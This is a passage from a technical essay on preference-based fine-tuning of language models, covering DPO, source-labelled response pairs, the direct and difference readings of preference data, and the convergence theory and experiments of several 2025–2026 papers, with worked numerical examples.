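where c is the stronger teacher and r the weaker. This is similar to adding log p+ − log p− to log π_ref. The step helps if the part of this difference that points towards the truth outweighs any part that reinforces the student's existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors seldom line up. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The result assumes that the teachers are random apart from their accuracy,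 whereas two language models from one family probably share many habits.

### Differences other than quality

Source labels reflect every difference between the generators, so it matters how closely those differences track quality. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, its labels matched the source labels for 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the source labels made little difference to the average score for this pair of generators (62.9 compared with 63.4).

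*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that the agreement depends on the task. When exactly one response in a pair matched the reference answer, the larger model had written it 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Such pairs made up less than a quarter of the data, because usually both answers were wrong. The paper also reports that responses from one pair of models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, did not improve a stronger student.

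Geng and colleagues found that the student's performance rose with the average quality gap between paired responses up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. They made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured the gaps using GPT-4o's ratings. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse than before training. They suggest that DPO had made good responses less likely, since both generators were much stronger than the student and the probabilities of both responses fell during training.

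Safety may be an example of an unwanted difference. After training on the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B scores lower than Qwen 1.5B on these tests, 57.6 against 71.1, so the labels may have made Tülu less resistant. But Tülu's score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the larger model is the more resistant one, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. All three datasets used the same prompts, which may account for some of the drop.

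Style is easier to measure. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature predicts source labels. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If we guess that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both or neither have them, we will be right 75% of the time. In general, the accuracy is

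½ + ½ |f+ − f−|,

where f+ and f− are the frequencies of the feature in the two generators. Collecting more pairs from the same models doesn't shrink this gap. Pairs made by editing can avoid it if the edits leave the style alone, because the feature is then equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a judge-labelled dataset made for the OLMo 2 1B model and generated new responses from pairs of larger and smaller models. In three of the five pairs they tested for length, the larger model's response was longer more than 80% of the time. In the other two, both pairs of OLMo 2 models, length predicted the label poorly. They also trained a classifier on formatting features, such as bold text and mathematical notation, to separate chosen from rejected responses in two datasets of mathematical answers. It scored 83% and 100% (area under the ROC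 curve), where 50% is chance.

They then trained models on the new pairs and compared them with models trained on the original dataset. They also drew responses from nine generators and used each generator's benchmark results, rather than a judge, to decide which response to mark as chosen. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Original judge-labelled data | Single pairs of generators, average | Nine generators, no judge |
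|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The log-ratio rewards ranked the training pairs correctly more often with a single pair of generators than with the original data, but the benchmark gains were smaller. We would expect this if the models were learning to recognise the generators' styles. The evidence for that explanation is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not vary the style features alone, and the nine-generator data also differed in response quality.

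Curci and colleagues' results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that source-labelled pairs worked as well as the standard data for both Tülu and OLMo 2 7B. Curci and colleagues trained different models and did not test the successful pair of Qwen 2.5 generators, so the choice of generators or students may explain the disagreement. Neither result shows that model size is generally a reliable substitute for a judge.

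In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that pairs from two weak reasoning models improved an 8-billion-parameter student model about as much as pairs of stronger responses that a program had checked for correctness. They then had a single model write all the responses and varied which ones were correct. The student's average in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct answers were chosen over incorrect ones. It also rose when incorrect answers were chosen over correct ones, and every combination ended between 71.9% and 73.0%. If the labels recorded only differences in correctness, reversing them should have made the student worse. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the quality of the reasoning, which can differ between two responses regardless of their final answers. Some of the improvement might also have come from training on this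 kind of text, whichever response was labelled as preferred.

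## When do preferences describe the target policy itself?

Under the direct reading, a judge favours a response more the more likely the target policy is to write it. A model that learned to predict the judge's choices would then learn the target's probabilities without a reference policy. This requires people's choices to follow a probability distribution over responses.

Dumoulin and colleagues assume that an annotator chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities under p*, which is known in psychology as the Luce choice rule. They cite Sanborn and Griffiths, who used the rule to sample from a person's implicit distribution. A participant repeatedly chooses between a current item and a proposed one, and the chosen item becomes the current one. If the participant follows the rule, moves from y to y′ are as frequent in the long run as moves back, so the sequence visits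 each item in proportion to p*. Choices between pairs can therefore reveal a whole distribution if people follow the rule.

### From a distribution to choices and back

Dumoulin and colleagues generalise the rule with what they call a *preference behavior distribution equation*. It turns a distribution p into a score,

Ω(y) = f(y) log p(y) + g(y), with f(y) > 0,

and y beats y′ with probability σ(Ω(y) − Ω(y′)). The function f determines how strongly probability affects the choice, and g adds anything else that affects it. The Luce rule has f = 1 and g = 0. DPO has f = β and g = −β log π_ref.

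Suppose that the annotator's choices come from p* through one of these equations, and that we fit a policy π using the same f and g. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that the best-fitting policy is p* itself. If π fits the choices perfectly, its scores can differ from the annotator's only by a constant c. The terms in g cancel, which leaves

p*(y) = π(y) exp(c/f(y)).

If c were positive, p* would be larger than π for every response, and if c were negative, it would be smaller. In either case the two could not both sum to one, so c is zero and the policies are equal.

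The theorem assumes that we know f and g, that the model can represent p*, and that we have unlimited data in which every pair can occur. In a simulation where each response was a single number, 32,768 comparisons were enough for a small network to recover a distribution with two peaks.

The Luce rule is an awkward choice for text because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long responses have low probabilities even under a model that writes only long responses. Dumoulin and colleagues therefore propose a length-normalised rule that compares average log-probabilities per token, with f(y) = 1/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. To compare the two rules, they trained small language models on sentences of different lengths and used them as artificial annotators. The table shows how often each annotator would prefer a sentence of at most 20 tokens to one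 of at least 30.

| Sentences the annotator learned from | Luce rule | Length-normalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths below 50 tokens | 99% | 36% |
| 1 to 20 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 30 to 50 tokens | 97% | 5% |

Under the Luce rule, an annotator that writes only long sentences nearly always prefers short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues consider this unrealistic and note that preferences in real datasets slightly favour longer responses.

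Fitting the wrong rule changes the optimum. Say p* gives 0.2 to a response of two tokens and 0.8 to a response of four. Under the length-normalised rule, the annotator compares √0.2, or 0.447, with the fourth root of 0.8, or 0.946, and picks the longer response 68% of the time. A policy fitted with the same rule recovers 0.2 and 0.8. A policy fitted with the Luce rule gives the longer response only 0.68, because its optimum is proportional to p*(y)^(1/|y|). (Pooling two annotators with different tastes is another kind of mismatch, which comes up later.)

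### A target language model behind the labels

Yun, Kim and colleagues build training methods on the direct reading in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025), which later became *Beyond RLHF*. They assume that an ideal language model π* exists and that

P(y beats y′ | x) = π*(y|x)^γ / (π*(y|x)^γ + π*(y′|x)^γ).

The exponent γ determines how strongly differences in probability affect the choices. If π* makes y four times as likely as y′, y wins 80% of comparisons at γ = 1 and 67% at γ = 0.5. As γ approaches zero, the win rate approaches 50% for every pair.

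This is the earlier direct reading with γ in place of β. It has the same ambiguity of scale, and in practice the trainer chooses γ. For the judge with exp(r) equal to 4, 2 and 1, the target is (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) if γ is 1 and (0.762, 0.190, 0.048) if γ is 0.5.

The assumption leads to three training objectives. *Preference maximum likelihood* minimises the average of

−log σ(γ log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x))),

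which is the DPO loss with the reference policy removed. *Preference distillation* fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to match the reward model's predicted probabilities of winning, instead of the recorded wins and losses. Under the assumption, the fitted reward estimates γ log π* plus a constant, so the reward model already describes the target. But we can't sample from it directly, because that would mean summing over every possible response.

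*Reverse KL minimisation* starts from the same reward model R̂ and uses reinforcement learning to maximise

E_π[R̂(x,y)] + γH(π),

where H is the entropy. This amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), with the reward model standing in for the unknown target. Yun and colleagues also add a penalty of β KL(π ‖ π_ref) to each objective when they train real models.

### How fast the estimate approaches the target

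With n comparisons, the policy π̂ from preference maximum likelihood satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_x[KL(π*(x) ‖ π̂(x))] ≲ (C/γ²) · ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Doubling the number of pairs halves the bound, so the error approaches zero as the number of pairs grows. The proof sets β to zero, so the guarantee does not depend on a reference policy. The guarantee requires three assumptions besides the choice rule.

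*Realisability* means that the set Π of policies we search over is finite and contains π*. The bound grows with the logarithm of the set's size, ln|Π|. For a network with 1.4 billion adjustable 16-bit weights, ln|Π| could be as high as 15.5 billion, far more than the number of pairs in any of the datasets discussed so far.

*Boundedness* limits how much log π(y|x) can vary. For every policy in Π, this log-probability must stay within R of its average over responses sampled from μ. The symbol ≲ omits a constant that depends on R, and the proof shows how large it can be. At γ = 0.5, this constant and the 1/γ² factor together multiply C ln(|Π|/δ)/n by about 160,000 when R is 1 and by nearly 4 billion when R is 2. Yet when R is 2, the most likely response can be at most 55 times as probable as the least likely one, while the probabilities of two ordinary paragraphs can differ by a factor of many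 billions. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but gives no usable estimate of how many pairs a language model needs.

*Coverage* concerns the gap between the responses in the data and those the target would write. The coefficient C is the smallest number such that, for every policy in Π, the average squared error in its centred scores under π* is at most C times the average under μ. It is at most the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x). If the sampler writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the target writes them with probabilities 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, the coefficient is at most 5.7. If the sampler wrote A once in a thousand responses, the coefficient could be as high as 571.

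Yun and colleagues prove the same rate for preference distillation. For reverse KL minimisation, their bound on KL(π̂ ‖ π*) is

ln(|Π|/δ)/n + (C_R/γ²) · ln(|R|/δ)/n,

where |R| is the number of candidate reward models and C_R is the coverage coefficient for the policies they imply. Coverage now affects only the reward model, because the policy learns from its own fresh responses. That is an advantage if reward models come from a much smaller set than policies. Both this bound and the one for distillation also require Π to contain every policy that a candidate reward model implies.

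### Why RLHF would miss this target

Yun and colleagues' objection to RLHF, that its optimum becomes deterministic as β goes to zero, is only part of the problem under their assumption. With unlimited data, the learned reward is γ log π* plus a constant, so the RLHF optimum for any β is proportional to

π_ref (π*)^(γ/β).

This equals π* only if π_ref happens to be a suitable power of π*. With the entropy term added, the optimum becomes proportional to

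π_ref^(β/(β+γ)) (π*)^(γ/(β+γ)),

a weighted geometric mean of the two policies. Dumoulin and colleagues obtain the same kind of blend from another choice of f and g. Here are both optima at γ = 1 for the earlier reference policy, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the target (0.571, 0.286, 0.143):

| β | RLHF optimum | Optimum with the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.250, 0.375, 0.375) | (0.290, 0.355, 0.355) |
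| 0.1 | (0.997, 0.003, 0.000) | (0.520, 0.306, 0.174) |
| Approaching 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) |

In this example, no value of β makes RLHF reach the target, however many comparisons we collect, so RLHF is an inconsistent estimator of π*. With the entropy term, the trainer can eventually reach π* by lowering β as data accumulate. But this objection to RLHF applies only if we accept the direct reading. Under the difference reading, the RLHF optimum can be exactly the policy we want.

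### Experiments with the three objectives

Yun and colleagues tested each objective against its closest existing method by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They compared preference distillation with REBEL, which uses a squared loss to fit differences in log-ratios to differences in reward. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each model with human-written summaries.

| Method | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
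|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| REBEL | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Preference distillation | 62.5% | 75.8% |
| RLHF | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| Reverse KL | 61.5% | 74.6% |

With 600 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so most of the differences within these pairs of methods could be due to chance. The clearest difference is preference distillation's 5.7-point lead over REBEL with the larger model. The gap between the top two rows and the rest is much bigger, but the four better methods all use a reward model and fresh responses from the policy, and they took about two and a half days to train instead of three to six hours.

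Preference maximum likelihood stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO, with a KL divergence of 19.6 versus 33.5 for the smaller model and 30.4 versus 65.0 for the larger one. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the explicit KL penalty, which they computed on fresh responses.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Preference distillation and REBEL had nearly the same average over six academic benchmarks (68.3 and 68.2), but distillation had a higher reward model score (2,697 compared with 2,610). Yun and colleagues take this as further support for their assumption about preferences. This support is weak because the same reward model had also guided the training, and a better loss function could produce the same result even if judges did not follow π*. The experiments also kept the KL penalty, whereas the theory is about training without one.

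### Training without a reference policy

Under the direct reading, methods that drop the reference policy from the DPO loss can be understood as estimating the target policy. Fitting the score β log π(y|x) recovers the target if judges choose as Yun and colleagues assume and the trainer's β equals the γ in that assumption. If β is half of γ, the fitted policy is the target with every probability squared and rescaled, which is too concentrated. Inclusive learning, an earlier method that Dumoulin and colleagues identify with the Luce rule, sets β to 1.

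SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses the score (β/|y|) log π(y|x). Dumoulin and colleagues' theorem implies that a policy fitted with this score recovers the target if annotators follow the length-normalised rule with the same β. However, SimPO also subtracts a fixed margin m in its loss, −log σ(s_w − s_l − m), where s_w and s_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The theorem does not cover this loss. For a response that wins 80% of the time, the loss without a margin is lowest at a score difference of 1.39. A margin of 1 moves that minimum to 2.15, so the fitted policy exaggerates the annotators' preference.

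The theorem doesn't cover other losses either. Dumoulin and colleagues mention SLiC-HF, which rewards a larger gap in log-probability only up to a set size, and RRHF, which applies a ranking loss to length-normalised log-probabilities. These methods may train good models, but we can't interpret their optimum as the annotator's distribution without a separate proof.

### When the question is about probability

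The direct reading is better justified when someone asks the judge which of two things is more probable. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) study experts who have a belief about some numerical quantities and compare possible values for them. They assume that the expert's utility is log p plus random noise, where p is the density of the belief.

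The method starts from the options that won. When the pairs come from a uniform distribution, the winners' density p_w rises and falls in the same directions as p, but usually less steeply. Mikkola and colleagues prove that

∇ log p(x) = τ(x) ∇ log p_w(x),

where x is now a possible value and τ(x) a positive factor that varies from place to place. They learn the gradient on the right with a diffusion model (a network that generates samples by removing noise in steps), estimate τ from a Bradley-Terry fit, and use the product to draw samples from p.

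With simulated experts and 1,000 comparisons per dimension, this method worked well for simple shapes. For a two-dimensional target made of two crescents, the error (the Wasserstein distance between the estimate and the truth) was 0.44, against 1.29 for the previous method. For a 16-dimensional Gaussian, it was 5.00 against 5.50. Claude 3 Haiku, a language model, also made 220 comparisons between hypothetical Californian houses. The belief recovered from them resembled real housing data in several respects, although nobody knows the model's true belief.

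Even in this favourable setting, Mikkola and colleagues note that exact recovery requires knowing the type and amount of noise in the choices, which corresponds to knowing the link and γ. They also warn that sharp estimates become almost impossible when the belief covers only a small part of the sampled space, especially in many dimensions. A distribution over paragraphs is far harder to recover than any they tested.

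### Good answers that are individually improbable

Annotators usually judge which chatbot response is better, but a good response can be improbable because there are many ways to say the same thing. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model guesses someone's favourite pet with one of three messages, "dog", "cat" or "feline". Half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and cat lovers don't mind which word the model uses. A sensible target would give "dog" a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each.

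Half the people prefer dogs, so "dog" beats "cat" half the time, whereas the direct reading at γ = 1 predicts two-thirds. "Cat" and "feline" also split evenly, so all three messages have equal scores, and the direct reading gives each a probability of one-third for any value of γ. The model would therefore guess a cat two-thirds of the time, or 90% of the time if there were nine words for cats.

The underlying assumption is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that adding an option does not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two others. Xu and colleagues argue that preferences over text violate it because almost every message has near-equivalents. They consider the problem mild when a trainer fits a reward model to pairs and then optimises the policy, but report that inclusive learning fails badly even on ordinary pairs.

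They also tested a reward model on longer lists. When each list held one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller ones from GPT-4, the fitted model could score the concise style higher even though a large majority of annotators preferred the fuller style. For example, if 70% prefer the fuller style and their choices are split evenly among its three answers, each of those answers wins about 23% of the time and the concise one wins 30%.

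In the framework of Yun and colleagues, γ controls how strongly probabilities affect choices, but for any positive γ, the judge must favour whichever response is more likely under π*. A target might explain its answer 90% of the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and give a stock reply the other 10%. Each wording of the explanation then has a probability of 0.0009, so the framework predicts that the stock reply beats any one of them 99% of the time at γ = 1 and 62% at γ = 0.1. A judge who prefers explanations to the stock reply would contradict both predictions.

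Length normalisation helps if longer answers also have more wordings. If the explanation has 20 tokens and the stock reply has 5, the length-normalised rule predicts that the explanation wins 53% of the time. If both have 20 tokens, the prediction falls to 44%, because the rule corrects for length but not for the number of wordings.

The KL penalty can supply some of the missing information, since a reference policy has learned from ordinary text how often people use each phrase. Suppose the reference in the pet example is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). With β equal to γ, the entropy-regularised objective gives (0.41, 0.29, 0.29), so the model guesses a cat 59% of the time instead of 67%. A larger β would bring this closer to half, but would also weaken the influence of the labels. The policy converges to π* only if β shrinks as data accumulate, and the correction then disappears. Yun and colleagues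 suggest that a well-aligned reference could improve the constants in their bounds, but that would only speed up convergence to the same π*.

The assumption is useful only if the same π* both explains the judge's choices and is a policy we would want to deploy. If we define π* as the distribution proportional to exp(r/γ), the assumption holds whenever the Bradley-Terry model does, since both readings fit the labels equally well. But in the pet example, that π* guesses a cat two-thirds of the time, and proving that a method converges to it doesn't make it a policy we would want. A single π* most plausibly meets both conditions when each answer has essentially one wording, as in multiple-choice questions, or when the judge is already comparing probabilities. For longer answers, the judge's preferences might still follow the target's probabilities for different meanings, but we would need another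 source, such as a reference policy, to divide each meaning's probability among its wordings.

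## When do preferences describe only the change from the reference policy?

Under the difference reading, the comparisons determine only the factor that multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities. In the pet example, "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal scores, so every factor is the same and the policy doesn't change. If the reference gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so does the target, and the number of words for cats no longer matters. But a reference that gave "dog" a probability of 0.9 would also stay unchanged, although only half the people prefer dogs.

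Won and colleagues published a theory of this interpretation in May 2025. They revised the paper in October 2025, while it was still under review, and retitled it *Differential Information Distribution*. The theorems below come from the May version.

### The change as a piece of information

Won and colleagues treat the step from reference to target as a Bayesian update. Let X be some property of a response, such as being safe, and let P(X|y) be the probability that response y has it. They require two things of X:

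P(X | y, π_ref) = P(X | y)

π*(y) = P(y | π_ref, X)

The first condition, conditional independence, is that whether a response has property X depends only on its text, not on which model wrote it. The second defines the target policy as the reference policy conditioned on X. The *Differential Information Distribution* (DID) is P(y|X), the distribution over responses that have X when all responses are equally probable beforehand.

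By Bayes' rule, the second condition becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y) P(X|y) / P(X|π_ref),

where P(X|π_ref) is the share of the reference's responses that have the property. The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is therefore proportional to P(X|y). Since the DID starts from equal probabilities, it is also proportional to P(X|y), so

P(y|X) = (π*(y)/π_ref(y)) / Σ_y′ (π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

We can picture the update as a filter. Suppose we sample from the earlier reference policy and keep A every time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time:

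| Response | Reference | P(X∣y) | Target | Target/reference | DID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 2.500 | 0.571 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.250 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.600 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.143 |

We keep 40% of the samples, and a quarter of those are A. The kept samples follow the target distribution under the difference reading with β = 1. Under the direct reading, the target would be the DID itself.

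A suitable X exists for any two policies that give every response a positive probability, so the definition places no further restriction on the target. Won and colleagues construct X by setting P(X|y) to c π*(y)/π_ref(y), with c small enough that no value exceeds 1. X need not be a recognisable property. The DID can also look nothing like ordinary text. If the target equals the reference, the DID gives every string of tokens the same probability, and almost all of these strings are gibberish.

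The filter suggests that the difference reading would suit judge-labelled pairs when the judge prefers y to y′ with odds P(X|y)/P(X|y′) and the trainer wants the reference's own responses, restricted to those with property X. The optimum of DPO with β = 1 is then exactly this restricted policy, even if the judge has never seen the reference. A smaller β makes the filter stricter. At β = 0.5, each response in effect has to pass two independent checks, and at β = 0.1, ten. Whether annotators choose with these odds is an empirical question, as it was for the Luce rule.

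### When two generators encode the change

For source-labelled pairs, Won and colleagues give a condition on the generators. The chosen responses come from the reference policy and the rejected ones, independently, from another policy, π_l. The condition is a power law between two ratios:

π_ref(y)/π_l(y) ∝ (π*(y)/π_ref(y))^β.

Going from π_l to the reference must change the probabilities in the same pattern as going from the reference to the target, apart from the exponent β. The score that explains source-labelled pairs is log(p+/p−), which here is log(π_ref/π_l). Under the power law, this equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, so

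P(y beats y′) = σ(β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

These are the preference probabilities of the difference reading.

Won and colleagues point out that trainers commonly fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did for the Anthropic dialogues. The reference then roughly imitates the source of those responses, which makes it less strange to assume that they come from the model one wants to improve. But the theorem also requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent, and in the Anthropic dialogues they probably were not, because human judges picked the winners.

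For any π_l and any β, the target proportional to π_ref (π_ref/π_l)^(1/β) satisfies the power law. The condition therefore always holds if we define π* as whatever DPO converges to. But if the trainer already has a target in mind, such as the reference's safe responses or the behaviour of a better model, the rejected responses must come from a policy that differs from the reference in exactly the opposite way from the target.

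### In what sense the log-ratio reward is unique

Suppose the preference probabilities have the form above, and we fit them using DPO's log-ratio reward with the same β. The best-fitting policy is then π*, by the theorem of Dumoulin and colleagues with f = β and g = −β log π_ref. As before, the scores in a perfect fit could differ from the true scores only by a constant, which must be zero because each policy's probabilities sum to one.

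Won and colleagues add that the log-ratio is the only reward for which the best fit is always the target. This is true if one formula must work for every possible target. Let r_π be the reward that the formula assigns when the policy is π. If the target is π*, the formula can fit the preferences at π = π* only if r_π* equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant. Any policy might be the target, so r_π must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for every π.

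For one particular target, other rewards also work. Consider

r_π(y) = 2 log π(y) + k(y), where k(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − 2 log π*(y).

This reward fits the preferences perfectly only when π = π*. Writing down k requires knowing π*, so the formula can't be used for training.

The result also depends on the preferences describing the change from the reference policy. If they encoded the target policy directly, the same argument would single out β log π instead. The trainer's β must also match the exponent in the data. With half the correct β, DPO would square the change.

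### The ideal source of rejected responses

Won and colleagues solve the power law for the policy that should write the rejected responses:

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) (π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β.

On a logarithmic scale, this distribution of rejected responses lies in the opposite direction from the reference to the target, and β times as far away. If the chosen responses come from the reference, it is the only distribution of rejected responses that works for a given reference, target and β. The preference probabilities determine π_ref/π_l up to a constant factor, and the constant is fixed because π_l must sum to one.

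With the filter example's reference and target, the ideal distributions are:

| β | A | B | C | How often A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.289 | 0.621 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.194 | 0.774 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.110 | 0.881 | 94% |

To get the middle row, we multiply the reference probabilities by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, which gives 0.04, 0.24 and 0.96, and divide by their sum, 1.24. With this generator, A is chosen and C rejected in 7.7% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 1.9%, so A wins 80% of the comparisons between them.

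Researchers disagree about whether rejected responses should be much worse or only slightly worse than the chosen ones. The formula implies that, for a given target, the right contrast depends on β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the rejected responses should come from a model almost indistinguishable from the reference. If a trainer combined β = 0.1 with the generator in the middle row, the optimum would give A a probability of 99.7% instead of 25%.

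The formula can't serve as a recipe because it contains π*. Anyone who could compute π*/π_ref for each response could use it to filter the reference's output and obtain the target without preference training. Won and colleagues acknowledge that the target is unknown and leave approximating it to future work, perhaps by repeated refinement with strong teacher models. An earlier, weaker version of the reference might also serve as π_l, if training so far has moved the model in the direction the trainer still wants. But the theorem would require the two steps to match for every response, not just to produce a similar improvement on average.

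### Does an ordering of policies imply the power law?

In the May version, Won and colleagues defend the power law by linking it to an assumption they find in other methods, including SimPO and SLiC. These methods try to increase a policy's *log-margin* on a pair, which is log π(y_w) − log π(y_l). For each pair, let a be the increase in log-margin from π_l to π_ref, and b the increase from π_ref to π*. They claim that the power law holds for some positive β if and only if a is sufficiently large exactly when b is.

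The power law implies a consistent ordering because a = βb for every pair, so a and b always have the same sign. The converse is harder to establish because the power law needs one β for all pairs, and matching signs on a single pair show only that β = a/b works for that pair.

Three responses are enough for a counterexample. Let π_ref/π_l be proportional to 4, 2 and 1, as before, but let π*/π_ref be proportional to 16, 2 and 1.

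| Pair | a | b | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | log 2 | log 8 | 1/3 |
| B over C | log 2 | log 2 | 1 |
| A over C | log 4 | log 16 | 1/2 |

Both steps increase the log-margin on all three pairs, but each pair needs a different exponent. With the usual reference, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), this target is (0.571, 0.214, 0.214). DPO gives B and C equal probability only at β = 1, where A gets 0.25 rather than the target's 0.571, so no β reaches the target. Requiring larger increases would not make the exponents equal. For example, raising all the ratios to the tenth power would multiply every a and b by ten and leave the three exponents unchanged.

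The proof has a gap because it treats an approximation as exact. When a and b are both large, the chosen response is almost certain to win under both sets of scores, so the KL divergence between their predictions is close to zero. The proof then applies a theorem about a divergence of exactly zero and concludes that the two ratios are proportional, with β = 1. But score differences of 10 and 20 give win probabilities of 99.995% and 99.9999998%, which are nearly identical even though one difference is twice the other. The proof also assumes that the chosen response is almost certain to win in every pair, but two independent generators sometimes produce the same pair with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

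An appendix gives a more general version. It multiplies the log-margins by factors α and β to make the differences large enough, and derives an exponent of β/α. But if all the increases are positive, any sufficiently large factors work, so the same reasoning would prove exponents of both 1 and 2 for the same three policies, which is impossible.

A consistent ordering across all pairs shows only that the two ratios rank the responses the same way. This doesn't affect the theorems about the log-ratio reward and the rejected responses, because they assume the power law, but it removes the main argument that the power law is a mild assumption. The abstract of the October revision no longer mentions the equivalence. It uses a power law to explain how log-likelihoods and the policy's exploration change during DPO training, and the accompanying notes mention a refined discussion of log-margins.

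### An experiment built to satisfy the theorem

Won and colleagues checked the theory on an artificial problem with 32 possible responses. Each policy had one adjustable number, or logit, per response, and its probabilities were proportional to the exponentials of the logits. They drew the reference's logits, θ_ref, from a standard normal distribution and set the other two policies as follows:

- target: θ* = θ_ref/τ;
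- source of rejected responses: θ_l = 2θ_ref − θ*.

The target is flatter than the reference when τ is above 1 and more concentrated when τ is below 1. The reference lies halfway between the other two policies in logits, so the power law holds with β = 1. The chosen responses came from the reference.

For the three-response reference, τ = 4 would give a target of (0.258, 0.339, 0.403) and a rejected distribution of (0.032, 0.222, 0.746). A would beat C 79% of the time because the reference generates A less often than C, so these preferences don't depend on quality.

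They first trained a policy with the score log π. This score has no reference term, so the policy converges to the preference distribution. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are) between this policy and the DID fell towards zero, which confirmed that the generators had produced preferences of the intended form.

They then compared DPO at β = 1 with SLiC, SimPO, ORPO (which compares odds and uses no reference policy) and Cal-DPO (a variant of DPO). DPO came closest to the target at each value of τ they tried. To make the comparison fair, they tried several settings for each of the other methods and kept the one that came closest to the target at any point in training.

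However, the data satisfied the theorem exactly, DPO had the correct β, and the policies could represent any distribution over the 32 responses. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra and shows that ordinary training can find the optimum. It gives no reason to expect the same ranking of methods when the pairs come from another process. If the experimenters had generated preferences in proportion to the target's own probabilities, log π would have been the correct score and DPO would have missed the target. (They also compared the two readings on real datasets, which a later section takes up.)

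### Other losses with the same target

The uniqueness theorem applies to the reward, not the choice of loss. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) develop *Bregman preference optimisation* (BPO), a family of losses that keep the log-ratio reward and have the same optimum as DPO.

They start from the fact that the ratios between a policy's probabilities determine the policy. Under the difference reading,

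π*(y_l)/π*(y_w) = (π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)) · R^(1/β),

where R is the odds that y_l beats y_w. The partition function cancels because it appears in both target probabilities. In the filter example, C beats A with odds of 1/4, and the reference makes C six times as likely as A, so at β = 1 the target makes C 1.5 times as likely as A. The same calculation gives 1.5 for B and A. The probabilities sum to one, so A must have probability 1/(1 + 1.5 + 1.5), or 0.25. This identifies the target without a reward model, but we still need to know the reference and β.

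Training then consists of matching the odds in the data, R_data, to the odds that the policy's log-ratio rewards imply:

R_θ = exp(−(s_w − s_l)), where s(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)).

To measure the mismatch, Kim and colleagues use a Bregman divergence. For a convex function h, this is

h(R_data) − h(R_θ) − h′(R_θ)(R_data − R_θ),

the height of the curve h at R_data above its tangent at R_θ. If h is strictly convex, the divergence is zero only when the two ratios are equal.

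We can't compute this directly, because the data contain wins and losses rather than odds. But the first term doesn't depend on the policy, and R_data can be removed from the last term. Multiplying the frequency of a pair by the odds that it would come out the other way gives the frequency of the reversed pair. We can therefore replace the average of h′(R_θ)R_data with an average over reversed pairs, in which R_θ becomes 1/R_θ. This leaves a loss that needs only the recorded pairs, the average of

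h′(R_θ)R_θ − h(R_θ) − h′(1/R_θ).

DPO corresponds to h(R) = R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R). The derivative of h is log(R/(1 + R)), so the first two terms of the loss add up to log(1 + R_θ). The third term also equals log(1 + R_θ), so the total is 2 log(1 + R_θ), twice the DPO loss.

With unlimited data, every strictly convex h leads to the same policy. If y_w wins a fraction p of its comparisons with y_l, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to R_θ is a positive factor times

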